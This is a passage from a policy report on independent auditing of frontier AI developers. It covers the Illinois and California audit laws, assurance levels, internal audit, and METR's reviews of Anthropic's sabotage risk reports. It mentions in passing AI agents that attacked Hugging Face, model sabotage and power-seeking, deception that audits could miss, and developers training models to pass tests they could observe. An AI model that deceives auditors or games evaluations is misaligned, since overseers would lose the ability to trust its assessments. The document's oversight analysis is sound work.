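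Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and show that they are competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result.

The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The report must describe the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed, and list the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and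 send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The act exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public records requests, but the audit clause entitles officials only to the redacted copy.

The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". If a report covered one model that the company withdrew in June 2030, the company would have to keep it until June 2035. The rule is less clear for a report on several models, or for a model that only employees use, since "deploy" in the act means making a model available to third parties. The clause covers only the report, so a later investigator might find a signed conclusion from 2028 but none of the logs behind it.

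### Four levels of assurance

Illinois does not specify how deeply an auditor must investigate. Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level includes the access given at lower levels. The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the higher levels assume early investment.

| Level | Length | Non-public information needed | What the auditor could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
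|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, its written reasoning, an overview of safeguards, formal statements by staff | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, decision records, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, deliberate concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
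| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data, detailed logs, internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

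Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An auditor needs at least AAL-2 to follow a single audit trail from past incidents to decision records, because lower levels do not routinely give access to both.

An audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. One cause is "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine the public product but miss a riskier internal model. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, so readers of an audit of ChatGPT alone would have learned little about that danger. Another cause is "configuration drift", in which the system changes after the test, as it did in the invented INC-52. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically after a material change. They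 also want yearly reviews of governance, extra reviews after releases and incidents, and automated monitoring of settings.

To protect secrets, auditors could work on site or on monitored devices, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. Only a few members of the team could see the most sensitive material. This restriction makes it harder to follow links between records, since the person who reads the incident log may not be allowed to read the release decision. A lead auditor would need to see enough of both to connect them.

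Auditors also need to keep their tests confidential, because a developer that could watch them might train its next model to pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that neither side can spy on. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on a small scale and not with models in public use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is withholding, as financial auditors' standards allow.

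To keep auditors independent, the proposal bars lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. It also calls for waiting periods when people move between auditors and developers, public disclosure of financial ties, and standard contracts so that companies can't shop for lenient terms. A separate body, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, would inspect the auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation. The US created that board after the Enron accounting scandal.

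### The internal audit function

A developer can also employ internal auditors, who check whether its controls work and report directly to the board. Risk and compliance teams help run those controls, for instance by maintaining the risk register or preparing filings, and usually answer to senior managers. If the head of research pressed the risk team to lower a rating, an internal auditor could tell the board without asking the head of research first.

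The EU code requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking how they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It lets them decide who does the checking. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that independent checks at frontier developers extended to company-wide governance. They set out four choices for a developer that wants an internal audit function.

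The first choice is what to audit. Audits of a model's behaviour give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most, can delay releases and don't protect against theft of the weights. Audits of the systems around the model test whether logging, monitoring and access controls work in live use. Governance audits cost the least and examine who may approve or stop a release. For a single audit trail, the surrounding systems are a good place to start, because an auditor might discover that the software doesn't log rejected tool calls before an investigator needs those records.

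An in-house audit team exposes fewer secrets, but an outside firm may be more independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists and decides which material each specialist may see.

They also recommend auditing different things at different intervals. At the pace cited earlier, an annual audit would cover about three releases at once. Auditors could do quick reviews in between. A review of the 27 June alert might have reached OpenAI's board before hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, but only if someone had thought the alert important enough to audit.

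The last choice is what auditors can access, which can range from policies and organisation charts to incident records, staff interviews, code and logs. A company can reduce the risk of a leak by giving auditors different levels of clearance, having them work in a sealed environment, or limiting how long they have access and how much they can retrieve.

Internal auditors work for the company they examine. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier researchers who warned that auditors' independence may be hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founder. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone not enough to reassure outsiders.

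### What reviewers have seen so far

As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. In a small but growing number of projects, government institutes had seen more, including models' reasoning and internal documents. The most detailed public accounts of confidential access come from METR, the research group that later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

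In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions by a model that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique and written answers to questions, and let it interview key employees. METR (2025) judged that the redactions in the public version were justified on balance. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

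METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety, so it could judge the removals in a way that public readers could not. It concluded that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could safely have released part of one.

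Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR. In one answer, it disclosed that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic staff checked those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. After METR sent its first draft, Anthropic revised its report, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

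The clearest evidence that auditors need the underlying records comes from a dispute over a staff survey. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five originally answered that it could, and Anthropic followed up to clarify their answers. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five never directly gave the negative answer Anthropic counted. METR learned this from Anthropic's unpublished account of the follow-up, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

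The error did not change the overall conclusion. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of its own tests and the model's public record. Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks or months when METR completed its two 2026 reviews, so the reviews could not have affected the decision to release it.

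Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of both reviews but did not, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. The non-public materials that METR lists for these reviews include no board minutes, release decisions or system logs, so METR was mostly testing Anthropic's written argument. The investigators at OpenAI did read detailed trajectories, but they agreed to leave out the company's safeguards. None of these reviews traced an incident back to the decision that had allowed it.

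### California's rules for auditors

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. The law creates a voluntary scheme in which the state can recognise "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems and models. These bodies must show that they have the necessary expertise, use credible methods and are independent of the companies they assess.

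Governor Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting "covered" audits from that date. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes these as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework".

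Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability for harm. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that moved some deadlines up by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies.

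California's rules for auditors are stricter than Illinois's in some ways. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so a later investigator could check the evidence behind their conclusions. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. Illinois's audit clause has no equivalent waiting period and does not require auditors to keep their evidence.

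### Objections to relying on auditors

An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the developer can hire someone else next year. Illinois lets the developer choose its auditor. In other industries, a common warning sign is a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. If a firm audited only the six members of the Frontier Model Forum and each paid the same, each would supply about 17%. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards arrangements in which the developer doesn't pay the auditor directly. A regulator could, for instance, collect a levy from developers and assign the auditors itself.

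METR avoids this problem by refusing payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to their models. A harsh review could put that access at risk, so a legal right of access like the one in Illinois may protect independence as much as a ban on fees would.

Qualified auditors may be harder to find than the money to pay them. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company covered by the Illinois law about 0.2% of its yearly revenue. But many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them, and private companies' shares can be hard to sell. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor with no such ties. That would enlarge the pool, but readers of the audit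 would have to trust the lead auditor to notice a biased answer on a subject the former employee knows better.

Standards are also at an early stage. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's laws partly because national and international AI standards were still developing, Xinhua reports. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. Illinois can start audits without such criteria because its auditors mainly check whether a company followed its own framework. But a company with a vague framework will find it easier to pass than one that made precise promises. Auditors could reduce this advantage by listing the promises that were too vague to check.

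An audit can miss whatever nobody recorded. If staff discussed the 27 June alert only by phone, no document would show who argued for stopping the evaluation. Interviews can fill some of these gaps, which is one reason to prefer AAL-2 to a review of documents. Auditors can also compare the developer's logs with a supplier's, or compare total computing use with the list of known training runs. A large unexplained difference could mean that the company left a run off the list.

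Even complete records can contain an incident that nobody has noticed. An auditor who read a random 1% of a developer's test runs would probably miss a break-in that left traces in only one of them. The auditor could more usefully check how the developer searches its own records, for instance by planting a few fake incidents and seeing whether the search finds them.

### Choosing who reads the record

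Auditors are one of several possible readers of a developer's confidential records:

| Reader | Likely access | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | Potentially everything, at any time | Can warn the board early | Works for the company |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the law or contract allows | Can check decisions without removing the records | The company usually chooses and pays |
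| Regulator | Filings, and records it can demand | Can punish violations | Few expert staff, and companies may be less candid |
| Neutral body | Selected records from many companies | Can find shared problems | Knows less about each company's decisions |

An outside auditor with AAL-2 access is probably the best reader of the four for questions about one company's decisions, but a neutral body can more easily spot patterns across the industry. An auditor with several clients might notice that the same outside testing company had exposed all of them to the internet, as Irregular's test environments did, but a confidentiality agreement could stop the auditor from warning anyone. Audit contracts should therefore let auditors warn others about shared suppliers without naming the clients.

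The legal risks described in the previous section also apply to audits. A company may refuse to show an auditor its lawyers' files for fear of losing privilege. Illinois's exemption from public records requests would not stop a plaintiff from demanding the unredacted audit report in a lawsuit. Companies may therefore press auditors to soften their wording, even after giving them full access to the records.

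Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing, under rules that governments set and enforce. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and that dividing the work avoids giving one institution too much power over AI. But a regulator can act on an auditor's warning only if it understands the problem. If an Illinois auditor finds a serious deviation and the company redacts the explanation, the Attorney General will know that something went wrong but may not know what it was. The state could fix this by letting a few officials read the unredacted passage at the company's offices, under the same security rules as the auditor.
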